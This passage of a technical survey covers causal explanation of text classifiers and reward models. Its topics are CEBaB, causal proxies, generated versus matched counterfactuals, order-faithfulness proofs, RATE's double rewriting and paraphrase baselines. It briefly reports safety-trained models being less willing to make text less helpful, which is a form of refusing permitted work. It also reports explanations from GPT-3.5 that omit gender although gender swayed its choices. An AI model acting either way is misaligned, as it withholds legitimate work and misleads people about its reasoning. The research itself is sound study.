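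The label "unknown" makes the comparison with a different dinner even harder, because it describes the text rather than the dinner. Abraham and colleagues describe a guest who complained that a restaurant was overbooked and had not honoured a reservation. The guest also gave the food three out of five on OpenTable, but the review does not mention the food. Changing a concept to "unknown" therefore removes it from the review without changing the dinner. This is still reasonable to test, since a classifier receives only the text.

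A careful edit is better than a review of a different dinner for measuring the direct effect of food. CEBaB's causal graph has no arrows between the four concepts, so each concept's direct effect equals its total effect. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test whether a method handles mediators correctly.

CEBaB is also narrow. Its reviews are short and all about American restaurants. It covers only four concepts, and the classifiers all predict how satisfied a guest was. A method that does well here may do worse on a long medical record with dozens of related concepts. Abraham and colleagues recommend the dataset only for research on sentiment analysis and for testing causal explanation methods. Other researchers use it without comparing edit pairs. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), for example, uses it as a set of labelled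 reviews for a five-class prediction task, which does not require the rewrites to be accurate counterfactuals.

Using human rewrites as the reference may favour methods that edit text the way people do. Toker and colleagues argue that such a benchmark measures how well a model imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. This hardly mattered for the methods tested in 2022, which wrote no text, but it matters for language models that produce their own rewrites.

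## Replacing trained explainers with generated or matched texts

In 2022, Wu and colleagues used the human rewrites of restaurant reviews to train causal proxy models. A proxy is a copy of the explained model that predicts what the original would have output if a concept in the text had been different. Proxies reduced the errors considerably, but each explained model needs its own. A year later, Gat and colleagues tried to avoid this repeated training by using texts that any classifier can score. Either a language model writes a version of the review with the concept changed, or a program finds a real review that differs in that concept.

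### Causal proxy models

A proxy starts with the architecture and weights of the explained model, f, and trains on pairs of texts. The first text in a pair, x, is a review, and the second, x′, is a version in which one concept has a different value. In the simpler kind of proxy, each possible change has its own marker, an invented word that the program appends to the review. Four concepts with three values each make twelve markers. Training adjusts the proxy, P, to reduce a weighted sum of two terms:

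loss = D( f(x), P(x) ) + D( f(x′), P(x with marker) )

D measures how far apart two lists of class probabilities are. The first term makes the proxy imitate the explained model on ordinary reviews. For the second, the proxy receives the original review and a marker such as "food: negative", and has to predict the explained model's output for the rewritten review, which it never sees. After training, the rewrite is no longer necessary:

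estimated effect = P(x with marker) − f(x)

The second kind of proxy has no markers. Wu and colleagues reserve a part of its internal representation for each concept, such as 192 numbers in BERT's tenth layer for food. To train it on a change to bad food, they

1. run the proxy on any other review with bad food and save its food numbers;
2. run it on the original review, replacing the food numbers with the saved ones;
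3. adjust the proxy so that its output gets closer to the explained model's output for the rewritten review.

The replaced numbers are the proxy's only evidence that the food is now bad, so training pushes it to store information about food there.

Wu and colleagues trained both kinds on two sources of pairs. The human rewrites gave 19,684 pairs. Real reviews by different guests that agreed on every concept except one gave 74,574 pairs and required no rewriting. For comparison, they gave the same pairs to the S-learner and used some as examples in prompts for GPT-3, a large language model, which wrote its own edits. The table shows the errors for BERT with five classes, measured as in the 2022 test.

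| Method | Real pairs: L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Human rewrites: L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 edits | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Proxy with markers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with reserved numbers | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

In the 2022 test, the best results from any method on each measure were 0.74, 0.59 and 0.44. Both proxies beat all three, even without human rewrites. This is probably because a proxy trained on many real pairs for the same change learns roughly the average prediction for matching reviews, whereas the 2022 matching baseline relied on a single matching review.

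The source of the pairs matters more than the kind of proxy. With human rewrites, GPT-3 did about as well as the proxies for BERT and slightly better for the LSTM, although it wasn't trained for the task. Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark, because workers from the same project wrote the rewrites used for both training and grading. A method can therefore lower its error by learning how those workers edit.

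The proxies also classify reviews about as well as the models they copy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the proxies with reserved numbers trained on human rewrites scored 0.69 for BERT, 0.71 for RoBERTa, 0.68 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for the LSTM, compared with 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the originals. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest using the proxy in place of the original. The proxy explains its own predictions better than it explains the original's, with an L2 error of 0.37 instead of 0.47 for RoBERTa. This could suit a company that has not yet released its classifier, but someone turned down by the old classifier needs an explanation of the old one.

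Reserving numbers for each concept also makes it possible to measure how much a text's words affect the prediction through each concept. Wu and colleagues did this for a review that complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. The words' total push towards "positive" was −0.98 through the numbers for noise, −0.24 for ambiance, +1.11 for food and +1.16 for service. The numbers in the same positions in the original model gave totals between +0.03 and +0.26, with no visible relation to the concepts. The separation was imperfect even with reserved numbers, because "delicious" also counted towards service.

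A single proxy covers every concept change, but only for one explained model. A company that compares five classifiers has to train five proxies and retrain them all when it adds a concept. A proxy also produces no text, so if it estimates that bad food would lower a review's score by 0.4, nobody can read the counterfactual review and judge whether it is plausible.

### Asking a language model for the edit

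A generated edit is readable, and every classifier can score the same edit. The main difficulty is telling the language model which concepts to hold fixed. Gat and colleagues choose them from a causal graph of the concepts, using Pearl's back-door criterion. The fixed concepts must not include any effect of the concept being changed, and they must block every path that connects that concept to the text through one of its causes.

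In the graph for restaurant reviews, the circumstances of the visit affect all four concepts. The prompt for changing the service therefore lists food, ambiance and noise as concepts to keep the same. The guest's star rating must stay off the list, because service and food both affect it. If the prompt fixed the rating at three stars and specified better service, the language model would have to make something else worse.

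Investigators hold mediators fixed only if they want the direct effect. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste, in a graph where coughing can cause the sore throat. For the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to make it milder and keep the other two symptoms. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste, and mentioned that a cough can affect the throat. One edit left the throat almost as sore as before, and the other made it only slightly sore.

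This variation is appropriate, since a milder cough would spare some patients the sore throat and not others. But the proportions have to be right. If 60 percent of such patients would have had a better throat, about 60 percent of the edits should describe one, and nothing in the prompt ensures this. Gat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting the edits by the correct probabilities. Finding those probabilities takes medical data rather than a better prompt.

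Two of the three generators tested used ChatGPT. One was given only instructions, and the other was also given three example human rewrites per concept, so it needed just twelve for all four concepts. The third generator was T5, a much smaller language model trained on the full collection of human rewrites.

### Learning which real review to use

The alternative is to match each review with an existing one. The 2022 baseline compared reviews by their concept labels, but a program can also search the reviews with the new concept value for the one most similar to the original. An encoder network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

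Ordinary encoders are sensitive to the wrong things. A review that shares the original's topic and phrasing may describe worse food, and its score will then reflect the food as well as the service. Gat and colleagues therefore train an encoder for each concept. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and a change to good service, they distinguish four kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Example | Desired similarity |
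|---|---|---|
| Correct edit by ChatGPT | The same review with a friendly waiter | Highest |
| Valid match, a real review with the same other concepts | Praise for a cosy atmosphere, pizza and service | Second |
| Deliberately wrong edit | The same review with the decor left out and the waiter still rude | Third |
| Invalid match, a real review whose other concepts differ | A complaint about noise, prices and bland food | Lowest |

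The deliberately wrong edits share nearly all their words with the original, so an encoder that ranked texts by wording would place them near the top. This encoder ranks them lower, though still above the invalid matches because they preserve the writer's style.

Training uses a contrastive loss, which compares a text x with one that should be similar, x⁺, and one that should be less so, x⁻:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

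Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the similarities of x to the two texts, and τ, which Gat and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference between them. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.31. If training moves them to 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. The full loss is the sum of six such terms, one for each pair of rows in the table, which together enforce the whole order.

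The method uses a language model only during training. Small classifiers predict the concepts in each training text, sort the real reviews into valid and invalid matches, and discard any ChatGPT edit that also changed another concept. The encoder never uses the explained model's predictions, so one encoder per concept works for any number of explained models.

### Twenty-four changes and five models

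Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on all 24 concept changes in the restaurant reviews (six for each of the four concepts). They explained the predictions of DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2, a general language model that rated the reviews without any training on them. Matches came from a pool of about 730 real reviews. The table gives the error averaged over the five models and the three distances, first with one edit or match per review and then with the average of ten.

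| Method | One text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an ordinary encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
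| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits are clearly best here, and learned matching is the best of the matching methods. But the references are human edits of the same reviews, and a language model's edit resembles those more than another guest's review does. When Toker and colleagues later used texts with a known generating process, matching outperformed generation, though they did not test the learned encoder.

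With only one match, the encoder trained to predict ratings did no better than choosing a match at random. Matching with this encoder may have the same flaw as holding the star rating fixed. It gives similar representations to reviews with the same rating, so the chosen match tends to have nearly the same score as the original, which hides the effect of the change.

Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the pool to find out how much the pool limits matching. The learned encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09, lower than any generator's. These rewrites were also the references for grading, so choosing the right one gives an error of zero by construction. The result shows that the encoder selects a good counterfactual when the pool contains one, which the ordinary pool usually doesn't.

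The more elaborate parts of the training made little difference on that pool. When Gat and colleagues left out each kind of text in turn, the L2 error stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. It was 0.66 without any ChatGPT edits, and 0.65 when ChatGPT supplied the concept labels instead of people. The deliberately wrong edits helped only when the pool itself contained such texts. In that case, the error was 0.70 with the full training and 0.83 for an encoder not trained to avoid them. Someone matching among ordinary reviews could therefore skip the generated edits with little increase in error.

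A second test used tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, with the writer's age, gender and job as the concepts. GPT-4 wrote both the altered tweets and the references, and the matching pool contained only tweets on other subjects. Averaged over the one-text and ten-text results, the error was 0.39 for ChatGPT, 0.59 for learned matching and 0.62 to 0.66 for the other matching methods. Gat and colleagues concede that machine-written references may favour the generator, so the test only weakly supports ChatGPT's lead. It is better evidence that the learned encoder works across subjects, although its advantage over the other matching methods was small.

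### Why averaging helps, and when it stops

The average of ten random reviews had an error of 0.54, almost as low as the 0.52 for the single best match of the learned encoder. Any one review has peculiarities of length, tone and detail that move its score, and these partly cancel in an average. If each stand-in has the same systematic error b and independent random errors with variance σ², then

mean squared error of the average of K texts = b² + σ²/K

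Averaging over more texts reduces the typical error (the square root of this quantity), but not below b. With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the error is 0.32 for one text, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred.

The formula also suggests why averaging helped matching more than generation. ChatGPT's edits of one review share most of their wording, so they also share many of their errors. Averaging more matches helps only up to a point, because the tenth best match resembles the original less than the first, so b grows with K. When Gat and colleagues varied the number of matches for DistilBERT, the learned encoder's L2 error was lowest at about 20 matches and returned to its starting level only after 100.

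Averaging improved every method's overall score, but learned matching got slightly worse on one component of it, the norm difference, which rose from 0.39 to 0.41 for BERT and from 0.37 to 0.38 for RoBERTa.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generation. They measured how many seconds each method took with a single edit or match per text:

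| Method | One text | 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 2.45 | 245.3 |
| T5 | 0.84 | 84 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Learned matching | 0.03 | 0.27 |

For a single text, learned matching is about 80 times faster than ChatGPT and 28 times faster than T5. For 100 texts, it is about 900 times faster than ChatGPT, or about 1,100 times faster if both use ten texts per estimate. The factor grows because the encoder processed the 100 texts together, while the generators took almost exactly 100 times as long as for one text, which is consistent with handling them one at a time. Sending many requests to a language model at once would reduce the difference in waiting time, but not in computation or price. The measurements exclude the time to train the encoder.

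### Order-faithfulness

Many uses of an explanation depend only on the order of the effects. Someone auditing a hiring model may need to know whether gender affects its scores more than experience does, whatever the exact figures. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method S order-faithful if, for any two concept changes,

E[ S(change 1) ] > E[ S(change 2) ] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

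E is the average over datasets that the same process could have produced. The scores don't have to be effects, or even be on the same scale, as long as they rank the changes correctly. The ranking is signed, so a change that raises the prediction by 0.1 ranks above one that lowers it by 0.5. The definition doesn't cover ranking effects by size, for which an auditor has to take absolute values first.

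Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that every method that uses only observed data fails to be order-faithful for some model and some way of generating the data.

#### The assumption behind the first part

The proof defines an approximate counterfactual as a text x̃ for which

f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

Here ε is the error in the prediction. Over many texts, the errors average to zero, so the mean prediction for the approximate counterfactuals equals the mean prediction under the intervention. The method's score is the difference between two such means, so its expected value equals the CaCE. Expected scores are therefore always in the same order as the CaCEs they estimate.

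The theorem depends on the assumption that E[ε] = 0, meaning that the approximation gives the right expected prediction. It doesn't establish that this holds for ChatGPT's edits or for matched texts. Suppose the true effect of better food is 0.30 and that of better service is 0.25. If a language model also makes the whole review more cheerful whenever it improves the service, adding 0.08 to the score, the estimates are 0.30 for food and 0.33 for service, so service wrongly ranks above food. Adding more reviews wouldn't correct this. If the language model had added 0.08 in both cases, the estimates would have been 0.38 and 0.33, which are both wrong but in the right order.

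The assumption concerns the explained model as well as the texts. If a language model corrects typos as it edits, its edits may cause no systematic error for a classifier that ignores typos but a considerable one for a classifier that penalises them. Edits that work for one model may therefore give misleading estimates for another.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining time-series models, relaxes the assumption in a later version of the theorem. This version allows a systematic error but limits its average size, and the order of the effects stays correct if the error is small enough. When two estimates share a baseline and each is off by at most e, their order is correct if the true effects differ by more than 2e. With an error of up to 0.05, effects of 0.30 and 0.25 could be ranked wrongly, but effects of 0.30 and 0.15 could not. This version is more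 useful in practice because an investigator can try to estimate e by comparing some edits with careful human ones.

#### How observed data can mislead

For the second part, Gat and colleagues consider any method that uses only a list of texts, their predictions and the concept's value in each text. They construct two situations that produce the same list but in which the effects rank in opposite orders. The method must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in at least one.

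Suppose that changing concept A from low to high raises the prediction by 0.3 and changing concept B raises it by 0.2. Suppose also that a hidden cause H determines A, and that H is on exactly when A is low. A second model adds 0.2 to the original model's score when A is low and subtracts 0.2 when H is on. In the observed data these two adjustments always occur together and cancel, so both models make the same predictions.

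An intervention separates them. Setting A to high removes the bonus of 0.2, but H stays on and its penalty remains. The effect of A is now 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is less than B's 0.2. (The published formula has the bonus and the penalty the wrong way round, which would widen the gap between A and B, but swapping the signs repairs the proof.)

The new model is artificial because it has direct access to A and H instead of inferring them from the text. Gat and colleagues reply that in practice H could leave a trace in the text that the model picks up. The theorem also proves only that a bad case exists, so it doesn't show how often a simple comparison of means would go wrong.

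Matching blurs the division between the two parts. Once the encoder is trained, a matching estimate uses only real texts, their predictions and their concept values, as the second part describes. In the example, matching would rank A above B both before and after the change, and the ranking after the change would be wrong. This doesn't contradict the first part, because the matches would then have a systematic error. True causal assumptions protect a method from such errors, and a match satisfies those assumptions only if the causal graph includes every important confounder.

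Someone has to draw that graph, though Gat and colleagues expect the work to become more automatic. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), the language model being explained proposes the concepts and writes the edits, from which a program infers a graph. The inferred graph describes how the model gets from concepts to a prediction, but the confounders in a set of reviews depend on how the concepts arise in the world, which this graph does not describe.

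### What 500,000 estimates cost

Suppose a company wants to explain five classifiers on 10,000 texts, with ten concepts and one change per concept. That makes 100,000 changes and 500,000 effects to estimate across the five classifiers. Every method also requires each classifier to score the original texts, which takes 50,000 predictions. The table shows what each method requires beyond those predictions, assuming 1,000 training texts and a pool of 1,000 candidates for matching.

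| Method | Networks to train | Texts to generate | Further predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (CausaLM) | 10 to 50 language models and 50 classifiers | None | 500,000 |
| Proxies | 5 proxies | None, or 10,000 for training | 500,000 |
| Generation | None | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Learned matching | 10 encoders and 10 concept classifiers | None, or 10,000 for training | 5,000 |

Forgetting takes the most work to set up, because CausaLM repeats its training for every concept. It requires ten language models if all five classifiers were built on the same base model, and fifty if each has its own.

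Proxies need far fewer training runs, but they need pairs of texts for all ten concepts. Each explained model also has to score the training pairs before its proxy can learn from them, a step the table leaves out.

Generating the edits requires no training, and the same 100,000 edits can be used for all five models. At ChatGPT's measured speed, generating them one at a time would take about 68 hours. Averaging over ten edits per change would require a million edits and five million predictions across the five models.

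Learned matching needs so few predictions because its texts come from a fixed pool. Each of the five models scores the 1,000 candidates once, and every later match reuses those scores, even when ten matches are averaged. At the measured speed, the 100,000 searches would take about five minutes. It is less certain that matching reduces the amount of generated text. One training edit per text and concept makes 10,000 edits, but Gat and colleagues generated up to ten. With ten, training would need 100,000 edits, as many as the generation method needs. Matching would then require less generated text only if the company goes on to explain more texts or leaves the edits out of training.

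The methods also differ in how much work a new classifier or concept adds. For a sixth classifier, forgetting requires training ten new classifiers and possibly ten new language models, and the proxy method requires training one more proxy. Generation requires only 110,000 new predictions and matching only 11,000, including those for the original texts. For an eleventh concept, all five proxies have to be retrained, while generation requires only 10,000 more edits and matching only one more encoder and concept classifier. However, if the new concept is a confounder of the old ones, some of the old edits and encoders have to be redone because they did not hold it fixed.

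Much of the expense comes from explaining every text. If the company needs only average effects, it can generate edits for a random sample. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 500 texts has a standard error of 0.3 / √500, or about 0.013. Ten concepts would then take 5,000 edits instead of 100,000, which leaves money for people to check some of them.

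## Correcting for imperfect rewrites of scored text

A language model that rewrites reviews can make the same unwanted change in every one, and averaging over more reviews does not remove the resulting error. Reber and colleagues try to cancel this error by having the language model rewrite each text twice. They designed their method, RATE ("rewrite-based attribute treatment estimators"), for reward models, which developers use to train chatbots or to pick the best of several answers. A model meant to reward helpfulness may in fact reward length.

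RATE estimates the average effect (CaCE) of an attribute that each text either has or lacks. It needs only a numerical score, so it also works for classifiers, and one of its tests uses a sentiment classifier. Its estimate for a single text is noisy, but right on average if the method's assumptions hold.

### Unrequested changes

Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, such as its length, but it changed other things too. When it shortened a film review, it also removed the HTML codes for line breaks. When it changed the length of forum posts, it tidied their formatting and made their tone slightly more formal. If a post was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers explicitly forbade this.

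The attribute may also not apply to a text. In one conversation, a chatbot asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size", which is neither positive nor negative. GPT-4o rewrote the question to be positive and then negative again, which changed the phrase to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites to catch such cases and revise the instructions.

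Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in simpler edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, they asked language models to correct only the grammar of human-written essays, and the models still changed the meaning significantly.

### Rewriting twice

Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 to an answer's score for positive sentiment and 0.5 for clean spelling. A positive answer with typos scores 2.0. The true counterfactual is a negative answer with the same typos, which would score 1.0, so the effect of sentiment is 1.0. But the language model also fixes the typos:

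| Text | Sentiment | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Typos | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | Negative | Clean | 1.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Positive | Clean | 2.5 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, half the true effect. The two rewrites both have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the full effect, 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0.

For a negative answer with typos, a single rewrite overestimates the effect instead. The original scores 1.0 and its positive rewrite scores 2.5, which suggests an effect of 1.5. Rewriting the positive version back to negative gives an answer without typos that scores 1.5, so the difference between the two rewrites is again 1.0. If half the answers were positive and all had typos, the errors from single rewrites would cancel in the overall average, but they would not cancel if typos were more common in one group.

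In symbols, let R be the score and Re(y, w) the rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w, where 1 means that the text has it. The estimates are

for a text with the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
for a text without it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The original's own score appears in neither line.

The correction can reverse the sign of an estimate. ArmoRM, a reward model, gave a forum post about why people shake their limbs after stretching a score of 0.113. A longer rewrite scored 0.127, and shortening that rewrite again produced a version that scored 0.138. Length appears to raise the score by 0.013 when the longer version is compared with the original (a single rewrite), but to lower it by 0.011 when compared with the shortened version (a double rewrite). Reber and colleagues also publish scores for eight other forum posts, chosen at random. With single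 rewrites, length appears to raise the score of all eight, by an average of 0.019. With double rewrites, it raises the score of five, and the average effect across all eight is 0.002. Eight posts are too few for a reliable estimate, but in this sample nearly all of the apparent effect of length comes from other changes made in rewriting.

### What the theorem assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions:

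1. The score is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. The other depends on features that rewriting may change, such as spelling.
2. Each rewrite draws these changeable features at random from the same distribution, whatever the text looked like before and whichever way the attribute changes.

Call the two parts r and s, the features that stay the same z, and the changeable features of the first and second rewrites ξ₁ and ξ₂. For a text that has the attribute, the expected difference is

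E[ r(1, z) + s(ξ₂) ] − E[ r(0, z) + s(ξ₁) ] = r(1, z) − r(0, z)

The s terms cancel because ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution. This leaves the true effect, since the original and its true counterfactual also share their changeable features. If the texts are a random sample, the scores are bounded, and both values of the attribute occur, then the estimated average effect is unbiased and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n texts.

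The calculation holds for each text separately, so a pair of rewrites also gives an unbiased estimate of the effect for that text. But the random parts cancel only on average, so a precise estimate for one text requires many pairs.

### When the correction fails

Suppose clean spelling adds 0.8 to the score of a positive answer but only 0.2 to that of a negative one. The original still scores 2.0 and its true counterfactual 1.0, so the true effect is 1.0. The clean negative rewrite now scores 1.2 and the clean positive one 2.8, so the double rewrite gives 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6. A single rewrite gives 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is closer to the true effect.

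The figure of 1.6 is still the correct effect of sentiment among answers with clean spelling. Without the first assumption, RATE measures the effect in texts written in the language model's style. A developer may want that effect for a reward model, which will mostly score chatbots' answers, but it is the wrong one for a classifier of hastily typed customer reviews.

Classifiers almost always violate the first assumption if the score is a probability. Suppose clean spelling doubles the odds of "positive". It then raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.67, but one of 0.95 only to 0.97, because a probability can't exceed 1. The two gains are equal on the log-odds scale, so that is probably the better scale for applying RATE to a classifier.

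The second assumption fails if the language model makes an extra change only when rewriting in one direction. Suppose it adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text positive, and these raise the score by 0.2. RATE always compares a positive rewrite with a negative one, so its estimate is 1.2 for all texts, which is 0.2 too high.

The assumption also fails if the first rewrite destroys something that the second cannot restore. GPT-4o made a helpful summary of treatments for anxiety unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When told to make this helpful, it asked for more details about the pills. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.117 with a single rewrite and −0.007 with a double rewrite. Reber and colleagues publish a random sample of eight such texts. For the seven that were originally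 helpful, single rewrites give an average effect of 0.038 and double rewrites almost exactly zero.

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on helpfulness would be surprising, so in these cases the second rewrite probably made the estimates less accurate. GPT-4o rewrote the answers without seeing the questions, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation for attributes like helpfulness. They also warn that language models with safety training are less likely to comply when asked to make a text less helpful.

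### Texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it

RATE gives one estimate for the texts that have the attribute and another for those that lack it. Statisticians call these the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU), and the overall average effect is

ATE = share with the attribute × ATT + share without it × ATU

Both are scores with the attribute minus scores without it, even though measuring the ATT starts by removing the attribute.

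Suppose a reward model penalises answers that leave out necessary steps but is otherwise little affected by length. Of 400 answers, 100 are long and 300 short. Shortening the long ones would lower their scores by 0.1 on average (the ATT), and lengthening the short ones would raise theirs by 0.4 on average (the ATU). The overall effect is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325. A developer whose chatbot writes short answers, and who fears that training will make it long-winded, needs the ATU. Someone who wants to know how much length raises the scores of the existing long answers needs the ATT.

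Single rewrites can make the ATT and the ATU differ when the true effects are equal. In the example with typos, sentiment changed the score by 1.0 in every answer, but single rewrites gave estimates of 0.5 for positive answers and 1.5 for negative ones. Reber and colleagues found that double rewriting substantially changed the ATT, the ATU and the overall average when they estimated the effect of length in forum posts.

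### Tests with known effects

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a reward model, so Reber and colleagues looked for attributes that should have no effect. One was whether a film review starts with a vowel. In the examples they publish, the reviews that do so contain scrambled words such as "tilte" and "yoru", which a reward model may well penalise. These are ArmoRM's scores for the three such reviews in a random sample of ten:

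| Original | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the tilte I write …" | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws …" | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| "Imagine that you aer asked …" | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0.095 |

The single-rewrite estimate of an initial vowel's average effect on these scores is −0.021, because GPT-4o corrected the scrambled words when rewriting. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.000. Across all ten reviews, the difference of means is −0.020, the single-rewrite estimate is −0.004 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.001.

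Like Goyal and colleagues' null test, this test does not show whether the attribute changed. In two of the three reviews, GPT-4o fixed the spelling but left a vowel at the start ("In the title", "Until the last").

To test RATE on a classifier, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on a DistilBERT model that predicts whether a film review is positive. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assumed that length has almost no effect. They drew eleven samples of about 9,150 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The difference of means grew steadily across the samples, as it had to, because comparing long with short reviews in the last sample is the same as comparing positive with negative ones. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero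 throughout.

They repeated this with ArmoRM on 5,148 chatbot answers, measuring the effect of helpfulness while increasing its correlation with complexity. They expected a positive effect but did not know its size. The difference of means rose with the correlation, while the single-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant and the double-rewrite estimate varied even less. This shows that correlations in the data have little influence on RATE but, as with CausaLM's topics, the test cannot confirm the size of the effect.

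### Length bias in leading reward models

Reber and colleagues examined three of the best reward models of 2024. For FsfairX, the difference of means overstated the preference for long answers, so part of the model's reported length bias may come from the texts used to evaluate it. Its successor, OffsetBias, was developed to remove this and other biases. It no longer favoured length, but it penalised complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

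Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. Paying people to do it would have cost $12,500 at the 25 cents per rewrite that Abraham and colleagues paid for the restaurant reviews. People still have to read samples and adjust the instructions.

Length affects newer reward models differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark. They had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above a wrong one of ordinary length. The expansion should not have changed this rate, but it did for all five. The older model chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy, while several of the newer ones chose it less often. Fein and colleagues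 suggest that attempts to remove the preference for longer answers from the training data had gone too far.

They rewrote each solution only once, but the same language model wrote and expanded the solutions. The short and long versions therefore shared a style, which removes much of the error that RATE corrects. The measured effect still includes changes that come only with expansion, such as repetition, as it would with RATE.

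### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Many studies count how often an answer changes after an edit, regardless of direction, so random changes add up instead of cancelling. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1 percent. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, though the first alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

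One proposal is to use paraphrases as a baseline, as a drug trial uses a placebo. The paraphrase has to change about as many words as the edit, because larger paraphrases changed more answers. Yang and colleagues applied this baseline to an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. The edit had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, all of which used expressive language and the smaller model. A paraphrase may itself alter the meaning, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect.

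The method can still detect small effects. When Yang and colleagues changed the subjects of short biographies to women, a model's log-odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. Few answers changed, because the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

The paraphrase baseline and RATE correct different errors. RATE removes the average shift that rewriting causes, such as higher scores for clean spelling. The baseline measures how much scores move after any edit, which matters most for a single input. If changing an applicant's gender lowers the score by 0.1, but paraphrases of the same CV move it by 0.1 in either direction, one edit is no evidence that gender caused the drop. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) also generates texts that vary in one feature, but corrects for their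 other features with a statistical adjustment instead of further rewriting.

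## Comparing measured concept effects with a language model's stated reasons

A language model used as a classifier can also give reasons for its answers, and an investigator can check those reasons against measured concept effects. Matton and colleagues introduce the idea with a question about two applicants for a nursing job, an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 answers. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 percent of the time.

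None of the 200 explanations gave gender as a reason. Most cited skills and personal traits, and many cited age, treating either youth or greater age as an advantage to suit the answer. One suggested that the 26-year-old woman might have more energy. After the swap, another suggested that the 54-year-old woman had more experience of life and work. The researchers wrote the question to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that explanations can omit a concept that affected the answer, but not how often they do.

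### From answers to a faithfulness score

To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues use a second language model, GPT-4o, as an assistant:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and sorts them into categories, such as identity and behaviour.
2. It writes edited versions of the question, each with one concept removed or changed.
3. The researchers collect 50 answers with explanations from the explained model for each version.
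4. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and records which concepts they give as reasons.

For a question x, they then compare two numbers for each concept C:

effect of C = average over new values c′ of KL( answers when C = c′ ‖ answers to x )
citation rate of C = share of explanations that give C as a reason
faithfulness = correlation between effects and citation rates across the concepts in x

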